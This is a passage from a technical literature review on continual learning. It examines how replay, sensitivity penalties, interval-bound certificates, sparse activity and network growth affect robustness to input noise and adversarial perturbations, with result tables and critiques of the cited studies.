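The first is the image itself or the features at a randomly chosen layer. If $f$ is the vector of values there, DPCL replaces it with

$$\check f = (1+\mu_m \xi_m)\odot f + \mu_a \xi_a,$$

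where $\xi_m$ and $\xi_a$ are random Gaussian vectors and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The amounts $\mu_m$ and $\mu_a$ are larger for classes that the network currently finds hard. DPCL then blends pairs of disturbed examples and their labels. The second place is the final layer, where several classifiers use weights drawn at random around a running average, and the network averages their predictions. DPCL also chooses which images to store according to how much these predictions disagree, and adjusts its learning rate.

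These are the results on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, with 2,000 stored images and five seeds (accuracy in percent, forgetting in points):

| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 36.9 | 45.0 |
| DPCL without image and feature noise | 40.9 | 42.3 |
| DPCL without random classifiers | 41.8 | 40.6 |
| DPCL without its storage and learning-rate rules | 42.9 | 39.8 |
| Full DPCL | 45.3 | 37.7 |

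Removing the image and feature noise lowered accuracy the most, by 4.4 points, but it also removed the blending of pairs, so the noise may account for only part of the drop. On 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, DPCL reached 30.9% accuracy and replay reached 22.4%.

Lee and colleagues argue that training with noise flattens the loss around each input, so small changes to an image matter less. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the loss DPCL minimises is an approximate upper bound on the loss under the worst small change. This gives reason to expect a smaller drop in accuracy on noisy images, including those of old classes if their stored images also receive noise during training. However, their tests measure accuracy and forgetting without adding noise to the test images.

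Wang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaMix*, did test on corrupted photographs. Their method builds on AugMix, which alters a training image in several ways and blends the results. Each altered version passes through a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotation or a reduction in the number of shades. The final image is

$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x),$$

where, in this formula, $m$ is the share of the original image and the $w_i$ are the shares of the altered versions. An extra loss term encourages the network to make similar predictions for the original and blended images.

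AugMix chooses the shares at random. MetaMix uses a small second network to choose them, based on features of the new and stored images, the loss on the stored ones, and how far training on one set helps or harms the other. At every step:

1. MetaMix splits the available operations randomly into two groups.
2. The main network trains on new and stored images altered with the first group.
3. The second network adjusts its choice of shares to improve the main network's performance on images altered with the second group.

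The split imitates corruptions that the network has never seen. None of the training operations is among the 15 corruptions in the test.

Wang and colleagues added each method to DER++, which replays images along with the network's earlier outputs for them. DER++ is unrelated to the DER in the earlier section on corrupted photographs. The network stored 500 images. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over five severities, first under Gaussian noise and then over all 15 corruptions.

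| Method | CIFAR-100, task named | miniImageNet, task named | CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 10.5 / 10.6 | 10.3 / 9.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| With AugMix | 59.6 / 64.0 | 43.5 / 52.7 | 19.6 / 23.0 |
| With MetaMix | 61.5 / 66.4 | 48.8 / 55.3 | 22.3 / 26.1 |

The DER++ results are suspiciously low. The network's clean accuracy was 75.6% on CIFAR-100 with the task named, but every corruption reduced it to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Even brightness changes had this effect, although the average included very mild severities. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept almost half its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs. A mismatch in how the clean and corrupted images were prepared could explain the difference, and training with varied contrast would make a network less sensitive to such a mismatch. The comparison between MetaMix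 and AugMix is therefore more reliable than the one with DER++. MetaMix gained 2 to 5 points under Gaussian noise, but did slightly worse than AugMix on miniImageNet photographs with altered contrast or pixelation.

The main paper gives no clean accuracy for AugMix or MetaMix, so these gains could reflect higher accuracy overall rather than less accuracy lost to noise. Wang and colleagues also measured how far accuracy on corrupted images from each task fell after the network learned that task. Subtracting the fall on clean images would show how much the loss from noise grew. But they warn that their measure is not meaningful for comparing methods here, because some methods are already close to guessing.

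### Replay when the stored examples are noisy

If a camera or sensor degrades, the images available for replay may be noisy. *Noise-Tolerant Coreset-Based Class Incremental Continual Learning* (Mucllari, Raghavan and Daniels, 2025) studied this problem using coresets, small sets of examples chosen to represent a whole dataset.

They started from CRUST, a method for training on data with some wrong labels. CRUST calculates how each example would change the network's weights, then chooses $k$ examples whose effects best represent the rest:

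$$S^* = \arg\min_{|S|\le k}\;\sum_{i}\,\min_{j\in S}\,\lVert \nabla L(x_i) - \nabla L(x_j)\rVert .$$

Correctly labelled examples tend to have similar effects, so they lie close together and make up most of the chosen set. An existing theorem states that the network will eventually classify every chosen example correctly if few enough of the chosen labels are wrong.

Mucllari and colleagues derived a new bound for noise in the images, $\tilde X = X + E$. It depends on the share of noisy examples and, unlike the theorem for labels, on the error remaining after training. It also includes terms for how much the noise alters the network's response to changes in its weights. To obtain these terms, they treated the response to a noisy image as the sum of the responses to the clean image and to the noise alone. This is exact for a linear network but generally not for a nonlinear one, so the bound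 is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating the exact size of the error.

They then adapted CRUST to class-incremental learning with two methods, Continual CRUST and Continual Cosine-CRUST, which update the classifier and the stored set together. They tested both methods on five datasets, including radar and medical images, that had wrong labels or noisy images. Existing replay methods were not robust to either kind of noise, and the new methods improved accuracy and reduced forgetting.

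These experiments concern learning from noisy data, so the improvement need not mean a smaller noise drop. Choosing the cleanest examples could even increase that drop. Replaying only clean images of an old digit gives the network no training on noisy ones, whereas adding fresh noise to the same stored images would. With a small store, the network may also become too sensitive to changes around the few images it replays, a risk covered in the next section.

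*Refined Coreset Selection* (2023) also used coresets for replay. It reports 79.9% accuracy on ten permuted-MNIST tasks and 65.9% on "Noisy PermMNIST", in which 10% of the training labels are wrong. Choosing the stored images at random gave 78.1% and 65.0%. *Learning to Continually Learn Rapidly from Few and Noisy Data* addresses small stores by learning a separate learning rate for every parameter and past task, and reports strong robustness when training under noise.

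### Sleep-like replay

Noise can also take the place of stored examples. Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, imitate the way a sleeping brain reactivates memories without outside input. After each task, their method works as follows:

1. It replaces the network's usual units with ones that either fire or stay silent, and scales up the weights to keep the network active.
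2. It feeds in random black-and-white images. Each pixel's chance of being white depends on its average brightness over all earlier training images.
3. It strengthens a connection when the units at both ends fire in turn, and weakens it when only the receiving unit fires.
4. After many such steps, it restores the usual units, and training continues with the next task.

The method needs only one average image, with no labels or old images. The noise works as replay because the weights still contain traces of old tasks, and these traces influence which units fire.

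On class-incremental split-MNIST, sleep raised final accuracy from 19.5% to 48.5%, while EWC reached 20.4%. A more recent method that blocks weight changes affecting old tasks reached 77.0%. Ordinary replay with 0.75% of the old data gave 79.9%, and adding sleep raised this to 86.5%. Sleep also raised iCaRL's accuracy from 65.5% to 78.1% with 100 stored images, but with 2,000 it stayed at about 93%.

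A small experiment with four simple images suggests how sleep might affect noise tolerance. Before sleep, an old image activated the new task's output units more strongly than the correct unit. Sleep made some of the connections to these competing units negative, which reduced their input. The correct unit's input did not change, so the margin increased. However, the negative connections could also increase the input gradient. Once the network classifies the old image correctly, sleep could therefore raise or lower the ratio of margin to gradient, and with it the network's robustness to noise.

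Krishnan, Tadros and colleagues tested distorted images separately in *Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for artificial neural networks* (2019). They trained a network on all the MNIST digits at once, then tested it on digits with Gaussian noise or blur. Sleep improved accuracy from about 20% to 50%. It also reduced the network's tendency to give the same answer for many distorted digits.

This experiment involved no old tasks, and Krishnan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network so that it would do badly on distorted images. They note that the same network can do well without sleep if it has a much larger training set. In the 2022 study, sleep greatly improved an undertrained network's accuracy on clean inputs but did not help a well-trained one, and sometimes slightly harmed it. Some of the improvement on distorted digits may therefore have been a general gain in accuracy.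 Later work by the group found that sleep improved robustness to adversarial attacks, but Tadros and colleagues point out that that version of sleep used real training images to drive the replay, not just their average.

*How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) reviews a wider range of brain-inspired defences, including sleep-like replay, and is less encouraging. It concludes that researchers had either not tested these methods on adversarial or natural disturbances or had found only marginal improvements over standard networks.

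## Trials of limits on sensitivity and of changes to the architecture

Replay trains a network many times on a small set of stored images, which can leave it robust close to those images and fragile everywhere else. Some methods counter this by limiting how much a change in the input can change the network's scores. Others alter the network's structure so that new tasks disturb less of it. Most trials of these methods used clean images and adversarial attacks. Only two of the studies below, one of sparse networks and one of growing networks, measured accuracy on images with random noise, and neither trained a network on tasks in strict sequence.

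### A penalty on sensitivity around replayed images

Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, mapped how the region of correct predictions around an image changes during replay on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks. After every task, they altered images from the first task along two directions, one random and one from a fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack, and recorded the margin at each point.

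After the first task, the correct class scored highest over a wide area. As training continued, this area tightened around images in the replay memory and eroded around images outside it, as the theory predicts when the ratio of margin to gradient falls. However, the maps cover only one random direction and include no measurements of the area's size, so they can't be converted into error rates under noise.

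In a second measurement, networks with smaller replay memories had larger Lipschitz constants and lower accuracy under attack. Bonicelli and colleagues also tried to guess which first-task images a fully trained network had in its memory. They made randomly altered copies of each image and averaged the correct class's lead across them. Images with a large average lead were more likely to be in the memory, and the guesses were better when the memory was small. A noise test should therefore leave out the stored images, because including them would make the network look more robust than it is.

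Their method, LiDER, adds a penalty on sensitivity to existing replay methods. A layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, written $\lVert W_k\rVert$ for layer $k$. With standard activation functions, the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole network is at most the product of these values:

$$L \le \prod_k \lVert W_k\rVert .$$

Calculating singular values is impractical for large convolutional blocks, so LiDER estimates a related quantity, $\lambda_k$, from each layer's outputs for the replayed images. For $K$ layers, the penalty is

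$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_k |\lambda_k - c_k| \;+\; \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_k |\lambda_k| ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms. The first keeps each layer near a target $c_k$, which the network learns during training, and the second pushes sensitivity towards zero.

Scaling down all the scores would lower the Lipschitz constant without making the network more robust, since the margins would shrink too. It would not lower LiDER's estimate, because LiDER first rescales each layer's outputs to a standard length. This rescaling also means the estimate is only a rough guide to the true Lipschitz constant.

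The table shows the class-incremental accuracy (%) of the replay method DER++ on clean images. The network for CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, was pretrained on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Stored images | DER++ | With LiDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 500 | 37.1 | 39.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 2,000 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
| miniImageNet | 20 | 2,000 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| miniImageNet | 20 | 5,000 | 30.4 | 35.0 |
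| CUB-200 | 10 | 400 | 49.3 | 57.9 |
| CUB-200 | 10 | 1,000 | 61.4 | 68.0 |

The average gain over five replay methods was 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, 2.1 on miniImageNet and 4.4 on CUB-200. The penalty has to act on the replayed images. When the researchers applied it to the current task's images instead, DER++ with 500 stored CIFAR-100 images fell to 34.8%, lower than with no penalty.

On the maps, the region of correct predictions around replayed images hardly shrank with LiDER. The researchers did not report accuracy on noisy images, but they did give some stored images wrong labels. At the highest rate of wrong labels, DER++ lost about 8.4 points both with and without LiDER, and LiDER's lead over plain DER++ went from 2.1 points to 2.0.

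### Adversarial perturbations that guide training

AdvCL, the method in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, works on a language model. Its inputs are embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. It has three modules:

- **Intra-Smooth** finds a small change to the embeddings that raises the loss, then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It does this for a quarter of each batch.
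- **Proto-Clip** tracks the average internal representation of the current task and penalises examples that come too close to it.
- **Inter-Align** changes the embeddings of some current examples so that their representations move towards the previous task's average, and trains on the result.

The experiments trained a set of add-on weights for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, and kept its original weights frozen. The model learned six text tasks in turn, with 2,000 training examples each. Four were classification tasks, such as detecting anger in tweets, and the other two were summarising news articles and writing headlines for them. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), two strengths of projected gradient descent (PGD), random changes to the embeddings, and typing errors and synonym substitutions in the text.

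The paper reports how much performance on each of the first five tasks changed after the model learned it, both with and without attacks. The difference between the two changes is the added drop defined earlier, with attacks in place of noise. In the table, performance is the average over all six tasks after the model learned the last one. This average combines accuracy with a word-overlap score for the two writing tasks, both on a scale of 0 to 100. The figures under attack are also averaged over the five attacks.

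| Method | Clean | Attacked | Change, clean | Change, attacked | Added drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 55.2 | 37.5 | −2.1 | −7.5 | 5.4 |
| With Intra-Smooth | 55.9 | 43.2 | −1.1 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| With Proto-Clip | 55.3 | 36.2 | −2.3 | −7.9 | 5.6 |
| With Inter-Align | 55.4 | 39.3 | −1.3 | −3.5 | 2.2 |
| With all three | 56.6 | 44.2 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| EWC | 55.4 | 36.6 | −2.1 | −8.1 | 6.0 |
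| Replay | 55.6 | 40.9 | −0.1 | −1.8 | 1.7 |

Without protection, the model's performance dropped more than three times as much under attack as on clean text. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) did nothing to prevent this. Intra-Smooth removed most of the added drop, and replay also reduced it considerably. Random changes were only one of the five attacks, and the paper gives no separate results for them, so the drop could grow much less under noise alone.

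The modules usually improved both clean and attacked performance, and the paper concludes that improving one need not worsen the other. Mi and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training with a small replay memory sharply reduced clean accuracy on photographs. AdvCL's perturbations are much milder. In a check on all six tasks, each altered embedding was still closest to the original word. The result also depends on the size of the perturbation. With Intra-Smooth alone, forgetting on clean text was 2.7 points at a size of 0.10, 6.0 at 0.15 and 1.6 at 0.30.

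Replacing Intra-Smooth's calculated perturbations with random ones of the same length gave a clean performance of 55.1, about the same as with no protection. A random perturbation has to be much longer than an adversarial one to have the same effect, so longer random perturbations might still help.

### Interval bounds and a hypernetwork

Interval bounds can prove that no change up to a certain size will alter a prediction. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, combined them with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The method works as follows:

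1. Each task has its own short list of numbers, which the method learns during training. The hypernetwork turns this list into a full set of weights for a classifier.
2. The classifier receives a box instead of a single image, in which every pixel can lie anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Each layer calculates the range of values that its outputs could take.
3. The loss combines the ordinary loss at the centre of the box with a worst-case loss, which gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.
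4. When a new task arrives, a penalty keeps the weights that the hypernetwork generates for old tasks close to their previous values. The method stores the lists of numbers but no old images.

If a layer's inputs have centres $\mu$ and each can vary by $r$ in either direction, its outputs have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the biases, and $|W|$ the weights without their minus signs. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.3, each of which can vary by 0.1. The last layer has no biases and calculates two class scores, with weights (2, −1) for class A and (−1, 2) for class B:

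- The score for A is $2\times0.8 - 0.3 = 1.3$ and can vary by $(2+1)\times0.1 = 0.3$, so it lies between 1.0 and 1.6.
- The score for B is $-0.8 + 2\times0.3 = -0.2$ and can also vary by 0.3, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.1.

The lowest score for A is above the highest for B, so the prediction is certified, meaning that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter it. In a hidden layer, the activation function would then act on both ends of each range. A standard function that replaces negative values with zero would change the range for B to 0 to 0.1.

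The bounds are often too cautious because they assume each score can reach its worst value independently. With weights (2, 1) and (1, 2), the scores would range from 1.6 to 2.2 and from 1.1 to 1.7. These ranges overlap, so the prediction is not certified. But the margin between the scores is the first pixel minus the second, which starts at 0.5 and can fall only to 0.3, so the prediction is safe.

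Interval bounds are conservative and become looser with each layer, which makes it difficult to train on large boxes. A variant called Interval MixUp therefore trains on blends of two images. The box around each blend is full size near either original and shrinks to a point halfway between them.

#### Accuracy with and without the task identity

These are the results for the variant with Interval MixUp when the task is named, and for SHIELD when it is not (accuracy in percent after the last task):

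| Benchmark | Tasks | Clean, named | AutoAttack, named | Clean, not named | AutoAttack, not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted-MNIST | 10 | 98.0 | 80.1 | 97.5 | 79.8 |
| Rotated-MNIST | 10 | 98.3 | 82.9 | 42.3 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 23.1 | 15.2 |
| miniImageNet | 10 | 62.7 | 57.9 | 19.2 | 12.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 64.3 | 51.8 | – | – |

When the task identity was provided, SHIELD was much more robust on photographs than double gradient projection, which had 36.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 32.1% on miniImageNet. On permuted-MNIST, SHIELD was slightly less robust (80.1% against 81.6%). In a single-seed comparison on the 40 TinyImageNet tasks, the same kind of hypernetwork without interval bounds had 63.8% clean accuracy, similar to SHIELD's, but only 46.4% under AutoAttack.

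The hypernetwork matters as much as the bounds. When Krukowski and colleagues replaced the hypernetwork with EWC and kept the interval training, clean accuracy fell to 58.8% on permuted-MNIST and 16.0% on CIFAR-100.

(They also assume that Ru and colleagues' odd FGSM results on CIFAR-100 come from two swapped columns, which would put the clean accuracy of double gradient projection at 67.2% instead of 48.0%.)

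AutoAttack is the better measure of robustness here, because PGD probably missed inputs that the network misclassifies. On permuted-MNIST, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.4%, while a single step of FGSM with a smaller limit on the perturbation lowered it to 79.1%.

If SHIELD isn't told which task an image belongs to, it generates a classifier for every task, runs the image through all of them, and uses the most confident prediction. This works on permuted-MNIST, where classifiers for other permutations tend to have low confidence. It fails on most images from the other benchmarks, whose tasks look more alike, and the number of classifiers to run grows with every task. The rotated-MNIST figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts a correctly recognised digit as an error if SHIELD picked the wrong rotation.

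#### What the certificates cover

On four benchmarks, Krukowski and colleagues plotted verified accuracy after every task, meaning the share of test images with a correct and certified prediction. With Interval MixUp, verified accuracy stayed close to clean accuracy, so disturbances inside the box reduced accuracy only slightly even after ten tasks. This is direct evidence against a drop that grows with the number of tasks, although it comes from a single seed.

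However, the box is very small, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on permuted-MNIST. Gaussian noise keeps all 784 pixels inside the box 95% of the time only if its standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most about a quarter of $\varepsilon$, so the certificate covers noise only up to about $\sigma = 0.0025$. Such noise is far too weak to affect an ordinary network. Stronger noise may still be harmless, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

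A smaller network, trained with a box about ten times as wide and without Interval MixUp, had 90.7% clean accuracy on permuted-MNIST and 88.4% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy dropped 2.3 points under attack, compared with 17.9 for the main version, but its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. Its certificates would cover noise up to about $\sigma = 0.025$.

The same paper presents a theorem that later training preserves a certificate if it changes the scores on the clean image by no more than half the certified margin, but this condition is not sufficient. In the earlier example of a linear layer, the weights changed from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 3, 0) and the clean margin stayed at 2. If each pixel can vary by 0.5, the lowest possible margin falls from 1 to −0.5, so the certificate is lost. By the theorem's test, 97.7% of the certified images on permuted-MNIST and 99.0% on CIFAR-100 kept their certificates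 after the last task. The verified accuracies are better evidence, because they come from recalculating the bounds.

### Sparse activity and gating

In a sparse layer, only a few units respond to any one image. A common way to make a layer sparse is to keep the $k$ largest responses and set the others to zero. Sparsity could reduce interference between tasks. If two tasks each activate a random 5% of the units, only about 5% of the first task's units are also active in the second, compared with about 50% if each task activates a random half.

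Sparse activity could also help with noise, because small disturbances in silent units don't reach the next layer. But it can hurt if noise changes which units are among the $k$ strongest, because the output then jumps instead of shifting gradually.

In *How Can We Be So Dense?*, Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019) tested the noise tolerance of networks with sparse connections and sparse activity. On MNIST, these networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones on clean digits and more accurate when the digits had random noise. The networks learned all ten digits together, so the experiment did not involve forgetting.

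*Avoiding Catastrophe* tested forgetting in networks that combine sparse layers with active dendrites. Each unit has several dendritic segments, which compare a context signal with their own weights. The best match strengthens or weakens the unit's response before the layer keeps only its $k$ strongest responses, so different contexts tend to activate different units. These networks forgot less than ordinary ones over sequences of up to 100 permutations, but the test digits had no added noise.

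A literature search found no study that measured both effects in one continually trained network. The two tests of the dendritic spiking networks described earlier were also separate.

Noise could also make a network with active dendrites choose the wrong context. In *Avoiding Catastrophe*, the context for a permutation is the average of its training images, and at test time the network uses the average closest to the test image. If two averages are a distance $d$ apart, a typical image is closer to the right one by $d^2$ in squared distance. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel changes this difference by an amount with a standard deviation of about $2\sigma d$, so a wrong choice would require a change of about $d/(2\sigma)$ standard deviations.

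For two permutations of MNIST, $d$ is about 6.6, so at $\sigma = 0.2$ the lead is more than 16 standard deviations. Noise should hardly ever change the context, except for unusual digits that lie close to the wrong average even when clean. For more similar tasks, with averages only 1 apart, the lead would be 2.5 standard deviations, and mistakes would be common when choosing among many such tasks.

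### Growing the network between tasks

A network can also make room for new tasks by growing. *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning* argues that when tasks differ a lot, changing the weights is not enough and the layer sizes should change too. Its central theorem states that if the total loss over all tasks so far changes by at least a certain amount over a sequence of tasks with a fixed architecture, choosing a new architecture can bring the change below that amount.

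The proof is weaker than the statement. It shows only that an upper limit on the change is lower when the architecture can vary. This makes an improvement possible but doesn't guarantee one, and it doesn't show that a fixed network must fail.

After each task, the method tries slightly larger layers on a sample of the data and keeps the best size. The old weights no longer fit the new layers, so it multiplies them by two new matrices:

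$$W_{\text{new}} = A\,W_{\text{old}}\,B^{\mathsf T}.$$

For example, if a layer's weight matrix grows from 50×50 to 60×60, $A$ and $B$ are both 60×50. The method first trains only $A$ and $B$, and then trains the whole network.

In the main experiment, networks learned ten sine curves in turn, with replay in every version. Resizing the layers and transferring the old weights gave an average squared error 39% lower than that of a fixed network. It also reduced forgetting, measured as the rise in squared error, from 0.0227 to 0.0144. Resizing with fresh random weights did little better than the fixed network, so most of the benefit depended on the transfer. These results are averages over three seeds and varied a lot between runs.

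The paper also reports that changing the architecture made networks more robust to noise. Its noise experiment used five sine tasks, with each training value given by

$$y = a\sin(bx+\phi) + \text{noise}.$$

The noise is in $y$, the value the network has to predict, and the input $x$ is exact. Such noise is like wrong labels in classification, so the experiment provides little evidence about tolerance of noisy inputs.

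The paper's graph benchmark does add noise to the inputs. Each example is a small network of about 15 nodes, and every node carries ten numbers. All tasks have the same five classes, but for task $t$ the benchmark adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $0.02t$ to those numbers, shifts them all by $0.01t$, and removes each link between nodes with probability $0.01t$. The first task, $t=0$, is undisturbed. By the tenth, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, the shift is 0.09, and about 9% of the links are missing.

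Noise level is confounded with the number of tasks, as described earlier, and two other disturbances also increase with the noise. Each new task also trains the network on noisier inputs, which could make it more robust to noise on the old tasks.

#### Expansion that preserves the network's answers

Feng and Panda (2020), in *Energy-efficient and Robust Cumulative Training with Net2Net Transformation*, tested a growing network on images with Gaussian noise. They trained an 11-layer convolutional network on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then expanded it to 19 layers and trained it on all 100. The expansion method, Net2Net, gives each new layer weights that pass its input on unchanged, so the deeper network initially gives the same outputs as the smaller one on both noisy and clean images, apart from the new output units. The transfer with $A$ and $B$ doesn't guarantee this, because those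 matrices start out random.

The expanded network had 70.5% clean accuracy, and a 19-layer network trained on all the classes from the start had 70.2%. The second network's accuracy fell more steeply as the noise grew stronger, so the expanded network had a smaller noise drop. The same happened on TinyImageNet, where a 13-layer network grew to 19 layers as the number of classes rose from 100 to 200. Feng and Panda show these results as curves, without giving the accuracies.

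The advantage was less consistent under adversarial attack. On CIFAR-100 with three stages of growth, the expanded network lost 17.8 points under FGSM at a strength of 0.01, while the network trained at once lost 22.2. On TinyImageNet with four stages, the two networks lost almost the same amount, 21.5 and 21.8 points.

Training in the second stage included all the earlier data, so the experiment could not measure forgetting. The experiment also enlarged the network and increased the number of classes at the same time. Training a 19-layer network first on 50 classes and then on 100 would show whether the extra robustness came from enlarging the network or from the order of the data. Withholding the first 50 classes during the second stage would then show whether any of the extra robustness remains in continual learning.
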